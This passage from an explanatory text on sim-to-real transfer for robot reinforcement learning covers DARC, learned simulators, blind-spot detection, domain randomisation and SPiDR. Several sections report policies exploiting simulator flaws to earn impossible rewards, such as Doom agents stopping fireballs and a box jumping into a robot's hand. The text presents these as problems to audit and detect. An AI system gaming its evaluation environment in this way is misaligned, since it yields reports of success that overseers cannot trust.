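Suppose the delivery robot turns into a wall in the simulator and slides along it. A classifier given only the position and the wheel command estimates a 10% chance that the data are real, because most of the data near walls come from the simulator. The estimate falls to 0.1% when the classifier is also given the slide. The correction is log(0.001/0.999) − log(0.1/0.9), or about −4.7, so the slide is about 110 times less likely in reality than in the simulator. Without the second term, the correction would also penalize the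 robot for being somewhere the real robot seldom goes. When the researchers left that term out, performance dropped considerably.

They tested DARC on four simulated tasks, using an altered simulator in place of the real world. In three tasks, one of the robot's joints worked in training but was broken in the target environment. In the fourth, an obstacle appeared only in the target environment. Policies trained without the correction did poorly there. On three tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained in the target environment, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience there. But on two tasks, ordinary further training in the target environment did about as well as DARC.

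In one run, the researchers calculated Δr for an arm with a broken joint but left it out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps. Δr fell steadily as the agent came to exploit the simulator's flaws, relying on movements that only the undamaged arm could make. Once the researchers added Δr to the reward, it rose again, reaching zero after about a million steps.

DARC needs real data throughout training, including data collected by the partly trained policy. In these experiments, the agent gathered experience in the target environment about a tenth as often as in the simulator. The hospital would therefore have to run a partly trained robot in its corridors, which the simulator was meant to avoid. Recordings from an older robot might serve instead, but the classifiers would have little basis for their estimates in places that robot had never been.

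DARC's mathematics also relies on the assumption that every real transition is possible in the simulator. DARC can steer a policy away from a slide that can't happen in reality, but it can't train the policy to handle a motor delay that the simulator never produces. DARC still worked on the obstacle task, which slightly violated this assumption. The simulator must also be fairly random, but engineers can add noise if it isn't.

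Even when these conditions hold, DARC makes the policy's simulated runs resemble good real runs, but the same policy may produce different runs under the real dynamics. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) reports that DARC policies usually lose performance when they move to the target environment. It proposes training a new policy to reproduce the simulated runs in that environment, using them as demonstrations.

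### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

In a conventional simulator, an impossible transition comes from a bug or shortcut in hand-written code. A *learned simulator*, or world model, is a neural network that predicts the next state or camera image from earlier ones and the robot's action. It can make errors wherever its training data were thin. Kieto's game, in which the policy learned to stop fighting, was a learned simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell an earlier example that also used the game Doom. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of the game, and it found moves, absent from the real game, that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed.

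*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the errors grow. The network uses its own predictions as input for the next step, so a small mistake early in a run contributes to later ones. Also, as the policy improves, it chooses actions unlike those in the network's training data. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm grasps an object in the learned simulator, but the same actions on the real arm miss it.

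In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained learned simulators on a published recording of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, walking. He trained policies inside three of these simulators and tested them in MuJoCo. Inside the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 runs ended in a fall. In MuJoCo, the same policies fell in all 80 runs, while a policy from the original developers' learned simulator fell in 10% of its runs. That policy's simulated return was only 2.07, compared with 3.79 to 5.13 for the others, so choosing by simulated return would have selected a policy that always fell in MuJoCo.

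The recording contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when given the true history up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. Singh worked alone and without hardware, and his MuJoCo model is itself a simulator, so the experiment shows that the two simulators disagree badly. MuJoCo is more believable here because the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 runs there.

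Learned simulators often fail to reproduce a policy's failures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, note that successful demonstrations dominate robot training data. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual success rates for four robot policies and found that a baseline learned simulator often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Its predicted success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, and the overestimates were clearest for the weakest policies. An improved version reduced the error to 7.08 points. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven learned simulators and found substantial gaps in how well they reproduced the ways policies fail and the conditions under which failures begin.

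A simulator can be good for evaluating finished policies and still be poor for training new ones. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned simulator that took failures into account predicted the real success rates of six policies with a correlation of 0.983 over 540 runs. Those policies had not been trained in that simulator, so they had no chance to learn to exploit its flaws.

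Engineers can also use the policy to find a simulator's flaws. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to lift a box inside a learned simulator. In one simulated run the box jumped into the robot's hand, and in another the hand pulled the box closer without touching it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and added the recordings to the simulator's training data. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of such recordings, the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. They don't report how well the robot did before they added the recordings, so it is unclear how much the recordings helped. The method also requires running policies that are known to be wrong, which is much less acceptable around patients than with a box on a table.

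### Auditing the simulator and the policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends auditing the simulator before any training by running simple hand-written policies, including one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one known to be bad. If any of them gets an impossible result, the simulator has a bug. Typical bugs include movement that the program applies twice per step and counters that carry over from one run to the next. The hospital can also run the policy of a robot that already works in its wards, and if that robot keeps crashing in the simulator, the simulator is wrong.

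Singh compared this last test with the usual measure of accuracy, using 18 copies of the developers' learned simulator that he had slightly retrained. All 18 predicted the robot's next few movements better than the original, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Running the developers' walking policy inside each simulator was a much better guide to which ones would produce policies that walked, although this was a secondary analysis.

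After training, the engineers should watch replays of the runs with the highest returns themselves, because those runs are the most affected by optimisation bias. The StarCraft team learned what its agents were doing only by watching them, and an automated judge may miss such behaviour. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a vision-language model that sometimes scored a task as complete or nearly complete when nothing in the video had changed.

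A program can check every run for broken physical rules, or *invariants*. For the delivery robot these might be:

- the robot never overlaps a wall, a bed or a person, either at the end of a step or on the way;
- it never moves further in one step than its top speed allows;
- its battery never gains charge away from the dock;
- no trip is faster than the shortest clear route at top speed, so 60 metres at 1 metre per second can't take 50 seconds.

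The first or last of these rules would probably have caught the sliding in Habitat. But a run can obey every rule on the list and still be wrong. For example, if the simulated floor has too much grip, a robot can corner faster than it could on a real floor without breaking any of the rules. Singh checked whether predicted joint positions agreed with predicted joint speeds, but as an alarm during a run, this check did no better than chance.

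Repeating the best runs in a second simulator can catch some of what the invariants miss. The policy should choose its actions afresh there, since a replay of the old commands would drift off course for harmless reasons. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the policy that scored 62.5 will average 50 in the second. A large drop shows which runs to examine, but not which simulator is wrong. The second simulator must not share the flaw that the policy exploits. Moving from Habitat to another simulator that also lets robots slide along walls would not have exposed a policy's reliance on sliding.

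*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, also recommends testing whether a policy can exploit a learned simulator's errors, because training inside the simulator can expose flaws that comparison with recordings misses. The engineers could train a few policies just for this test and then discard them. They also have to repeat the audit whenever they repair the simulator and retrain, because the agent may find a different flaw to exploit. After the hide-and-seek researchers fenced in their playground, the agents found exploits involving the ramps and boxes instead.

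## Real situations the agent cannot tell apart

Two real situations can require different actions and still look the same to the agent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car whose simulator contains ordinary traffic but no ambulances or fire engines. Training doesn't teach the car to distinguish an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so on a real road it drives on when it should pull over. More simulated training can't correct this, because driving on is always right in the simulator. The car's confidence in its choice doesn't reveal the error either, because an ambulance looks to it like vehicles it has met thousands of times.

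Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such a situation a *blind spot*. An observation o is a blind spot when the action the agent's policy chooses, π(o), is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that produce o.

The delivery robot could have a blind spot for beds. Suppose it observes a moving bed's position and size, but not whether a porter is taking a patient to a scan or an emergency team is running to the operating theatre. In the simulator, only porters move beds, so the robot learns to carry on along its side of the corridor. Retraining it on real trips wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would still have to respond to both situations in the same way. Pulling into a doorway for every bed would make its deliveries late, but never doing so would sometimes block an emergency team. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model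 to predict where it will make mistakes, so that the agent can ask for help there.

### Mapping the blind spots

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the method, which starts with a policy trained in the simulator and an *oracle*. The oracle is a person or better-equipped machine that observes the true state of the target environment and can provide a limited number of labels.

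1. The oracle either watches the agent and corrects its unacceptable actions (*corrections*), or does the task itself while a program compares its actions with those the agent would have chosen (*demonstrations*).
2. The program combines all the labels for each observation into one estimate of whether it is a blind spot.
3. A classifier learns from these estimates to predict blind spots among observations that nobody has labelled.
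4. When the agent later acts alone, it asks the oracle what to do wherever the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise follows its own policy.

The second step is necessary because the agent can't separate situations that the oracle can. The oracle marks the robot's action as acceptable when a porter passes and unacceptable when an emergency team does, but both labels end up under the same observation. With corrections, one unacceptable label proves that the observation is a blind spot, while no number of acceptable labels proves that it is safe. Suppose 10% of observations are blind spots, and in each of them the robot's action is wrong 1 time in 50. After n acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is

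0.1 × 0.98ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.9).

After 20 labels it has fallen only from 10% to 6.9%, and getting it down to 0.5% takes about 150.

Demonstrations can also produce misleading labels. If the oracle passes a bed on the left and the robot would have passed it on the right, both may be acceptable, but the program labels the mismatch unacceptable.

Nobody knows figures like the 10% and the 1 in 50 beforehand, so the program estimates them with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It first averages the labels for each observation. From those averages it estimates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe observations receive each label. It then uses these estimates to recalculate how likely each observation is to be a blind spot, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

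The classifier, a random forest, can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For instance, emergency teams might mostly use one lift, and the robot can observe whether it is near that lift. Blind spots are also rare, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would usually be right. To keep the classifier from learning to do this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until both classes are equally common. They then set the classification threshold so that the share of predicted blind spots in held-out data matches the share that the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimated.

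Even with the finished map, the robot can't recognise an emergency. The map flags every moving bed near that lift, so if 1 in 50 is an emergency, 49 of every 50 requests for help are unnecessary.

### Tests in two video games

The researchers tested the method in altered versions of two simple games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The version that stood in for the real world also had bad fruit, which the agent should avoid but couldn't tell apart from good fruit. Bad fruit fell only in the right half of the screen, so the agent's observations still contained a clue. In Flappy Bird, the agent flies a bird between pipes. In the "real" version, flying high on the way to a copper pipe was dangerous, but the agent couldn't see which pipes were copper. The oracle was a policy trained in the "real" version, and the tests involved no people or robots.

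The table gives results for a lenient oracle, which objects only to actions with much worse consequences than the best one. The F1 score combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. In the reviewed demonstrations, the oracle reviewed every mismatch and labeled whether the agent's action would have been acceptable.

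| Source of labels | Catcher: F1 on unlabelled observations | Flappy Bird: average reward | Flappy Bird: how often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. The classifier did even better with labels from randomly chosen states, scoring 0.70 to 0.83 in Catcher, but a hospital can't put its robot in random situations. The Dawid-Skene algorithm also did much better than a majority vote among the labels when the states were random, but only matched it with demonstrations from a lenient oracle.

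The researchers did not compare their agent with one that asks at random 14% of the time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking in the right places. Random asking can be hard to beat. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert in unfamiliar tasks. No method was best in more than three of the 19 simulated environments, and asking at random at a preset rate beat more sophisticated methods in several.

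### What demonstrations and corrections leave out

Demonstrations cover the states that a competent oracle visits, and such an oracle avoids danger. In Catcher, the oracle moved away from bad fruit early, so the data contained almost nothing about what to do underneath it. Corrections follow the agent's own path, so they come closer to its likely mistakes. But the oracle steps in before the worst happens, so these data also miss the most dangerous states. An agent that started a game close to bad fruit had no labels for its position and failed to identify it as one where it should ask for help.

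Reviewing the demonstrations removed the false alarms but made the Flappy Bird agent perform worse than one that never asked for help. The oracle had demonstrated flying low well before the pipe, and on review it judged that flying high would still have been acceptable at that distance. The agent therefore didn't ask there, flew high, and reached a dangerous region for which it had no labels. Without the review, mismatches between the agent's actions and the oracle's had made it ask earlier than necessary, which kept it out of that region.

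Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a remedy for each kind of feedback. For corrections, they estimate from the data where the agent would have gone next and extend each unacceptable label to those states, which brought the Flappy Bird reward closer to the best possible. For demonstrations, they add a session of corrections, which improved results in both games. But corrections require someone to watch constantly, and real people react late, so a program might attach their objection to the wrong action.

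A more accurate map can also lead to worse behaviour. In one Catcher experiment, the oracle demonstrated any acceptable action instead of always the best one. With 50,000 labels, the Dawid-Skene algorithm classified 93% of observations correctly, up from 48%, but the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, which raised the threshold for asking for help, so the agent asked 15% of the time instead of 29%. A hospital should therefore judge such a map by how many collisions the robot still has when using it, and choose a lower threshold if a collision is much worse than an unnecessary question.

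### When the human has blind spots too

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the generous assumption that the oracle is always right and replaces the oracle with a human helper who also errs systematically. In the paper's simulated motorway, the agent has trained among cars and trucks but never ambulances, while the human has demonstrated driving only on roads without trucks. The agent's sensors can detect ambulances in this version, but it has learned to ignore them because they never mattered in training.

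The method first looks for features that help to predict the human's actions and that the agent ignores. It then collects evidence about both parties:

- In the simulator, where the researchers assume that the agent is right, a predicted human action that is much worse than the agent's counts as a human blind spot.
- In the demonstrations, a disagreement counts as an agent blind spot if one of the ignored features is present, such as a nearby ambulance. Otherwise it counts as a human slip.

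Two classifiers learn from these labels. In each new state, one estimates the probability p_a that the agent has a blind spot, and the other estimates the probability p_h that the human has one. The agent acts if p_a ≤ p_h, and the human acts otherwise.

On the motorway and in a version of Catcher, this rule earned nearly as much reward as the best possible way of dividing control between the agent and the human. Either one alone did much worse. The trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else, and without the step that selects the right features, the program treated red trees as a sign of danger and gave the human control all the time. The human in these tests was also simulated.

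The rule compares the agent and the human but sets no minimum standard for either. If p_a is 0.7 and p_h is 0.6, the human takes over with a 60% chance of a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they do not handle situations in which both the agent and the human have a blind spot. A delivery robot could stop where it wouldn't block anyone, but a car at motorway speed can't stop as easily.

### What the supervisor can miss

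The supervisor who judges readiness may overlook the same things the simulator leaves out. It is much harder to notice from the scores of 10,000 simulated trips that none included an ambulance than to recognise an ambulance on the road. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that the human may fail to see where the simulator is incomplete, because neither human nor agent understands the other's blind spots. Danesh and colleagues chose not to use human judgement as the standard for when their agents should ask for help, reasoning that people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs it.

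The list of situations to check has to come from the hospital. Porters, nurses and accident reports are better sources than the simulator's scenarios. The definition of a blind spot also suggests a simple test that doesn't risk a collision. The engineers switch off the robot's motors, have staff push a bed past it at a porter's pace and then as an emergency team would, and compare the actions it chooses. If it chooses the same action both times and the staff agree that this would be wrong in one case, the engineers have found a blind spot.

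The person who labels the robot's actions needs to perceive what the robot can't. An engineer who watches only the robot's camera feed, without sound, would miss an alarm that everyone in the corridor can hear, and would mark the robot's action as acceptable even if the alarm made it wrong.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations at run time

No list will be complete, so researchers also try to detect trouble while the robot is working. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its detector needs no examples of failure and raises an alarm if either of two measures is too high.

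One measure is how far the network's internal features, f, lie from those it produced on its training data:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single feature that averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and d² is 9. The other measure is consistency. These models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the detector checks whether each new plan agrees with the unused part of the last one.

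The researchers tested the detector with two models on six real tasks, using about 80 runs of each policy. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means it can catch every failure without a false alarm. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 and were often better than those of much slower methods. The detector added at most 3 milliseconds to each round of planning. Random guessing would score about the share of runs that fail. That share differs between tasks, so a score of 0.63 on one task isn't necessarily worse than 0.8 on another.

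Unfamiliar situations are often harmless, like the red trees, so a detector that reacts only to unfamiliarity will raise many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures. The paper recommends raising an alarm when either condition is met if a failure could endanger people.

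The ambulance would be hard for all these detectors to catch, because the car drives past it smoothly and confidently. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which the features and the actions both look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives a possible example from a learned simulator, in which a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl went towards a banana, a more familiar object.

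If a network has learned to ignore whatever distinguishes an ambulance from a van, its internal features may hardly differ between the two, even when the camera images do. Danesh and colleagues found some evidence that using the image helps. They trained a program to decide when to call the expert, with full access to the expert and the test tasks. In 15 of 19 environments, it did better with the raw observations and the agent's internal signals than with the internal signals alone. But a detector that works from the raw image needs examples from the real environment to learn which differences matter.

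## Preparing the simulator and training for transfer

A team can reduce the sim-to-real gap before training and train the policy to tolerate some of what remains. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend building a simulator that includes every variable that matters for the task, reducing its differences from reality, and then choosing training methods that cope with the remaining differences. After training, the team tests the policy in the real environment, adjusts the simulator and trains again.

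The choice of sensor affects how much work this takes. Depth images usually differ less between simulation and reality than colour images, which are hard to render realistically. With a depth camera, the hospital's engineers would not have to simulate the lighting on every ward, but they would still have to account for the glass doors that give no depth reading.

### Measuring the robot and fitting the simulator

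For system identification, engineers record the commands they send to the real robot and the movements that follow, then search for parameter values that make the simulated robot move the same way.

*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a procedure for fitting a simulator to a legged robot. The team fixes the robot's body in place so that its legs move in the air, and records the target and actual angle of each joint. The unknowns are four parameters per joint (inertia, two kinds of friction, and a constant offset) and one command delay for the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 unknowns. The program starts 4,096 copies of the simulator, each with its own parameter values, and replays the recorded targets in all of them. As in the replay test, it scores each copy by the average squared difference between real and simulated joint angles. An evolutionary search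 then varies the values with the lowest error and repeats the replay and scoring.

The paper fits the whole robot at once because firmware alters the commands before they reach the motors, and testing a motor by itself could miss this. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) also found an advantage in using the robot's own movements. Its method needs only joint encoders, not torque sensors. On recordings not used for fitting, its average position error was as low as 7.54 milliradians (about 0.4 degrees), compared with 14.20 for a model trained on test-stand data, which came mostly from steady movement.

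Separate tests can still help engineers find which part causes an effect. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) drives a single actuator with a torque signal covering 0.1 to 100 hertz and calculates inertia, damping and delay from the response. It then measures the whole leg and subtracts the actuators' inertia to find what the linkage adds. Including the actuators raised one term of the simulated leg's inertia by 40%, and including the linkage as well raised it by 77%.

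Different parameter values can fit the same recording. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second and travels 30 cm after a stop command. With speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

vτ + v²/(2a).

At 1 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² give a stopping distance of 10 + 20 = 30 cm, but so do no delay and a deceleration of 1.67 m/s². At half the speed, the distances would be 10 cm and 7.5 cm. The engineers therefore need recordings at several speeds, or a direct measurement of the delay from the commanded and measured wheel speeds. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes a fit that first finds the lag between the commanded and measured pressures in a robot's artificial muscles, then holds that value fixed while fitting friction and the remaining parameters from the joints'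 motion.

The fitted simulator should also predict movements the engineers did not use for fitting. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) reports such a test on a Booster K1 humanoid, using a simulator with 60 motor and joint parameters fitted to data from joint encoders and a motion sensor in the body. Each of the three fitting methods it compared produced a model that predicted the robot's motion on new trajectories better than the original model did.

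Fitting the simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks, as the corridor example showed with the wheels that responded late. The fitted values also describe only one robot on the day of the recording. The battery will age, the wheels will wear, and a cleaner will mop the floor, so the hospital needs a policy that works across a range of parameter values.

### Choosing what to vary and how widely

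*Domain randomisation* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator. Let ξ stand for one set of parameter values, such as a floor friction, a load and a motor delay, and let μ be the distribution from which the program draws ξ. In the form that As, Qu and colleagues (2025) use in *SPiDR*, training looks for the policy that solves

max E[J_ξ(π)] subject to E[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d.

J_ξ and C_ξ are the expected return and cost return in version ξ, and d is the cost limit. Both averages are over draws of ξ from μ, a distribution the team chooses.

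In early work, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin and colleagues, 2017) varied the simulator's appearance, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng and colleagues, 2018) varied its dynamics. Teams now often vary both, along with sensor noise and delays. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a box whose simulated mass ranged from 0.1 to 1 kg and whose friction with the table ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They also varied the length of each action from 40 to 60 milliseconds and added errors of a few millimetres to the box's measured position. The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 grams, well inside the simulated range.

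The corridor example shows why the width of the range matters. Training without delay led to k = 1, where k is the share of its sideways offset that the robot corrects at each step, and one step of real delay then made the robot weave. If the engineers vary the delay from zero to four steps, k has to stay below about 0.35, or the weaving grows when the delay is four steps. But at k = 0.25, which is within that limit, a robot that turns out to have no delay needs nine steps to bring a 10 cm offset under 1 cm, whereas at k = 1 it needs one. If the engineers measure the delay first, they can use a narrower range and get a policy that corrects offsets faster.

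Iannotta and colleagues measured how much performance drops when one policy is used for many conditions. In a simulated pendulum task, they compared a policy trained with plain randomisation to one that received the true parameter values. When only the pendulum's mass varied, the plain policy scored −175 and the informed policy scored −148, where a score closer to zero is better. When gravity, length and mass all varied, they scored −575 and −384, so the gap grew from 27 points to 191.

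Teams can estimate the range from real recordings rather than guess it, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe, or widen it gradually, as OpenAI did for the Rubik's cube hand. Many teams also penalise large or abrupt actions during training, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the simulated dynamics.

Because the cost constraint limits an average, an agent can satisfy it and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose the simulated delivery robot collides on 0.5% of trips on 95% of floors, but on 10% of trips on the most slippery 5%. Its average collision rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%, just under the hospital's limit. If the real floors are like the slippery ones, the robot will collide on 10% of its trips.

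Even small simulator errors can lead training to choose an action that exceeds a safety limit in reality. An example by As and colleagues has two actions, one of which earns more reward but more often leads to a harmful state. For illustration, every simulated version might put the chance of harm at 60% for the higher-reward action and 50% for the other, while the true figures are 70% and 60%. If the limit is 60%, training picks the higher-reward action, which exceeds the limit in reality. More simulated versions won't help, because they all underestimate the chance of harm.

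Widening the range of a simulator parameter may not help if the simulator leaves out a relevant mechanism. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple driving model and tested it with a more detailed one that included tyre forces and motor behaviour. They widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its cost limit.

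### Adding caution where the simulated versions disagree

SPiDR (short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization") keeps the randomised training but raises the cost of actions whose outcome the simulator can't predict reliably. At each training step:

1. The policy chooses an action in one randomised version of the simulator.
2. The program tries the same action from the same state in n other versions.
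3. It calculates how much the resulting next states differ, v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, ..., sₙⱼ), where j runs over the components of the state, such as position and speed.
4. It replaces the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a), where λ sets the degree of caution, and leaves the limit d unchanged.

Suppose the delivery robot brakes at full speed and stops after 20, 22, 38 and 40 cm on four simulated floors. The variance is 82 cm². At half the speed, each distance is a quarter as long and the variance is about 5 cm². The penalty on variance therefore teaches the robot to approach beds slowly, even if it never hits one in the simulator.

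The theory behind SPiDR starts from a bound like the one by Tangri and Calliess. As and colleagues show that

C_real(π) ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average D,

where D is the *Wasserstein distance* between the real and simulated next states. Unlike total variation, it takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. L is the most that the future cost return can change per unit of distance between two states. For the robot that always stops 1 mm late, the earlier bound was 9,900. If L is 1 per metre and γ is 0.99, the second term in the new bound is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. But L can be very large near a bed frame, where a millimetre may separate a near miss from a collision.

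Nobody knows D before the robot runs in the real world, so SPiDR uses λ·v in its place. As and colleagues prove that the policy will stay within the real cost limit if λ·v is at least as large as the term it replaces. They also show that a suitable λ exists under certain assumptions, including that the real dynamics are close to the randomised ones, but the proof doesn't give its value. If every simulated version leaves out the motor delay, they may all predict the same next state, making v small where the simulator is wrong.

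Cautious driving can still protect against errors that v doesn't detect. In the race-car test with the missing tyre forces, SPiDR was the only one of four methods that kept the car within its cost limit.

The researchers also tested SPiDR on a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, then ran five real trials per policy with the car and ten with the Go1. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost 25% of its range, where the legs may hit each other. On both machines, plain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within the limit. SPiDR also earned more reward with the car, because the plain randomisation policies drove faster and often overshot the target.

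Training with a stricter limit instead of the penalty was not enough. With limits of 7.5 and 0 in simulation, the real car still exceeded its required limit. As and colleagues point out that a stricter limit adds the same margin everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty depends on the state and action. SPiDR needs little extra computing. In three simulated tasks, eight versions per step were enough to stay within the limit, and even 32 made training only slightly longer.

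To choose λ, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v in simulation, then pick values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They start real tests with the largest value and reduce it until the real cost comes close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, which the team has to judge from what it knows about the simulator. Later runs deliberately approach the limit. That may be acceptable with a toy car, but in a hospital it would require empty corridors.

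In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) independently tested SPiDR, though only in simulation. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, plain randomisation had an average cost of 9.63 in training but 35.92 in the altered test environments. A policy trained in a single version of the simulator did somewhat better in testing, at 29.62. SPiDR removed most of the excess, but its test cost of 11.20 was still slightly over the limit.

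### Letting the policy estimate its conditions

A policy that must be safe on every floor may drive slowly on all of them. If it could estimate within the first few metres how slippery the floor is, it could slow down only where necessary. A *context-aware* policy has a second network, the estimator, which turns recent transitions into a few numbers describing the current conditions. The policy receives these numbers, called the *context*, along with its usual observations.

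Iannotta and colleagues compared three ways to train the estimator for their box-pushing robot. In the first, the estimator learns to predict the simulator's true parameters, such as mass and friction. In the second, it learns to produce a context that helps another network predict the next state. In the third, it learns together with the policy to produce a context that raises the return. They tested each method on 12 combinations of real boxes and surfaces, with five pushes per combination. The table shows success rates averaged over three trained policies per method. In the harder task, the box's weight was unevenly distributed.

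| What the estimator learns from | Even weight: simulated | Even weight: real | Uneven weight: simulated | Uneven weight: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimator (plain randomisation) | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| True parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Policy's return | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

Learning from the next state worked best on average, but more than half of the real pushes still failed in the harder task. For the unevenly weighted box, the other two context-aware methods had about the same average real success rate as plain randomisation and a lower average return. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that context-aware policies beat plain randomisation in every setting. One of the three policies that learned from the return failed even in simulation, while the best of them succeeded on 63% of real pushes. With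 only three policies per method, a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Training on the true parameters may have helped so little because different parameters can produce the same motion. The force needed to slide a box slowly is roughly proportional to its mass times its friction coefficient, so a 0.4 kg box with friction 0.5 slides much like a 0.5 kg box with friction 0.4. The estimator is penalized for confusing the two boxes, although the policy could push both in the same way.

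The estimator also needs some experience before it can help. In the pendulum task, estimators that used 10 transitions usually did slightly better than those that used 30. Iannotta and colleagues attribute this to the extra time needed to collect 30 transitions, during which the policy may act on a faulty estimate. A delivery robot has to slip a little before it can learn that the floor is slippery, and it may be near a patient when it does.

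Han and Feng make the policy more cautious during this early period. Their policy also receives a context, but it predicts a distribution of future costs instead of only the average. At first it evaluates an action by its worst outcomes, and it includes more of the other outcomes as the estimate of the context improves. Suppose an action has ten equally likely future costs: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 10. The average is 2, but the average of the worst two is 7, so the policy would at first rate the action as much more costly.

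In the navigation task, the adaptive method had an average cost of 8.86, within the limit of 10, and earned slightly more reward than SPiDR (50 compared with 43). Plain randomisation earned 83 but had about four times the cost. In a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 20, the costs were 16.80 for the adaptive method, 18.53 for SPiDR and 21.58 for plain randomisation. Without the adaptive method's early caution, the cost in the navigation task began above the limit and fell only as the policy gathered experience.

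Han and Feng use simulation to work out how quickly the policy may become less cautious, so an error in the simulator could let this happen too soon. They also assume that real conditions lie within the randomised range and stay the same throughout the run. They acknowledge that a separate detector would be needed for a sudden change from dry to icy pavement. A freshly mopped stretch of corridor would cause the same problem for the delivery robot.

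### Mixing real data into training

Real recordings can also help train the policy itself through *co-training*, in which the policy learns from simulated and real examples together. Suppose the hospital has 20,000 simulated trips and 200 real ones, recorded while a person steered the robot. If the program draws trips at random, only about 1% of the training examples will be real. To make half of them real, it has to use each real trip 100 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy may then memorise details of those 200 trips.

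Aljalbout and colleagues report that co-training has helped robots that manipulate objects using cameras, as well as large general-purpose robot models, but they don't say by how much. They also describe a method that penalises simulated experience where its dynamics differ greatly from real recordings, with a similar purpose to DARC's reward correction. In both cases, the engineers have to keep some real trips out of training, because testing the policy on trips it was trained on would make it look better than it is.

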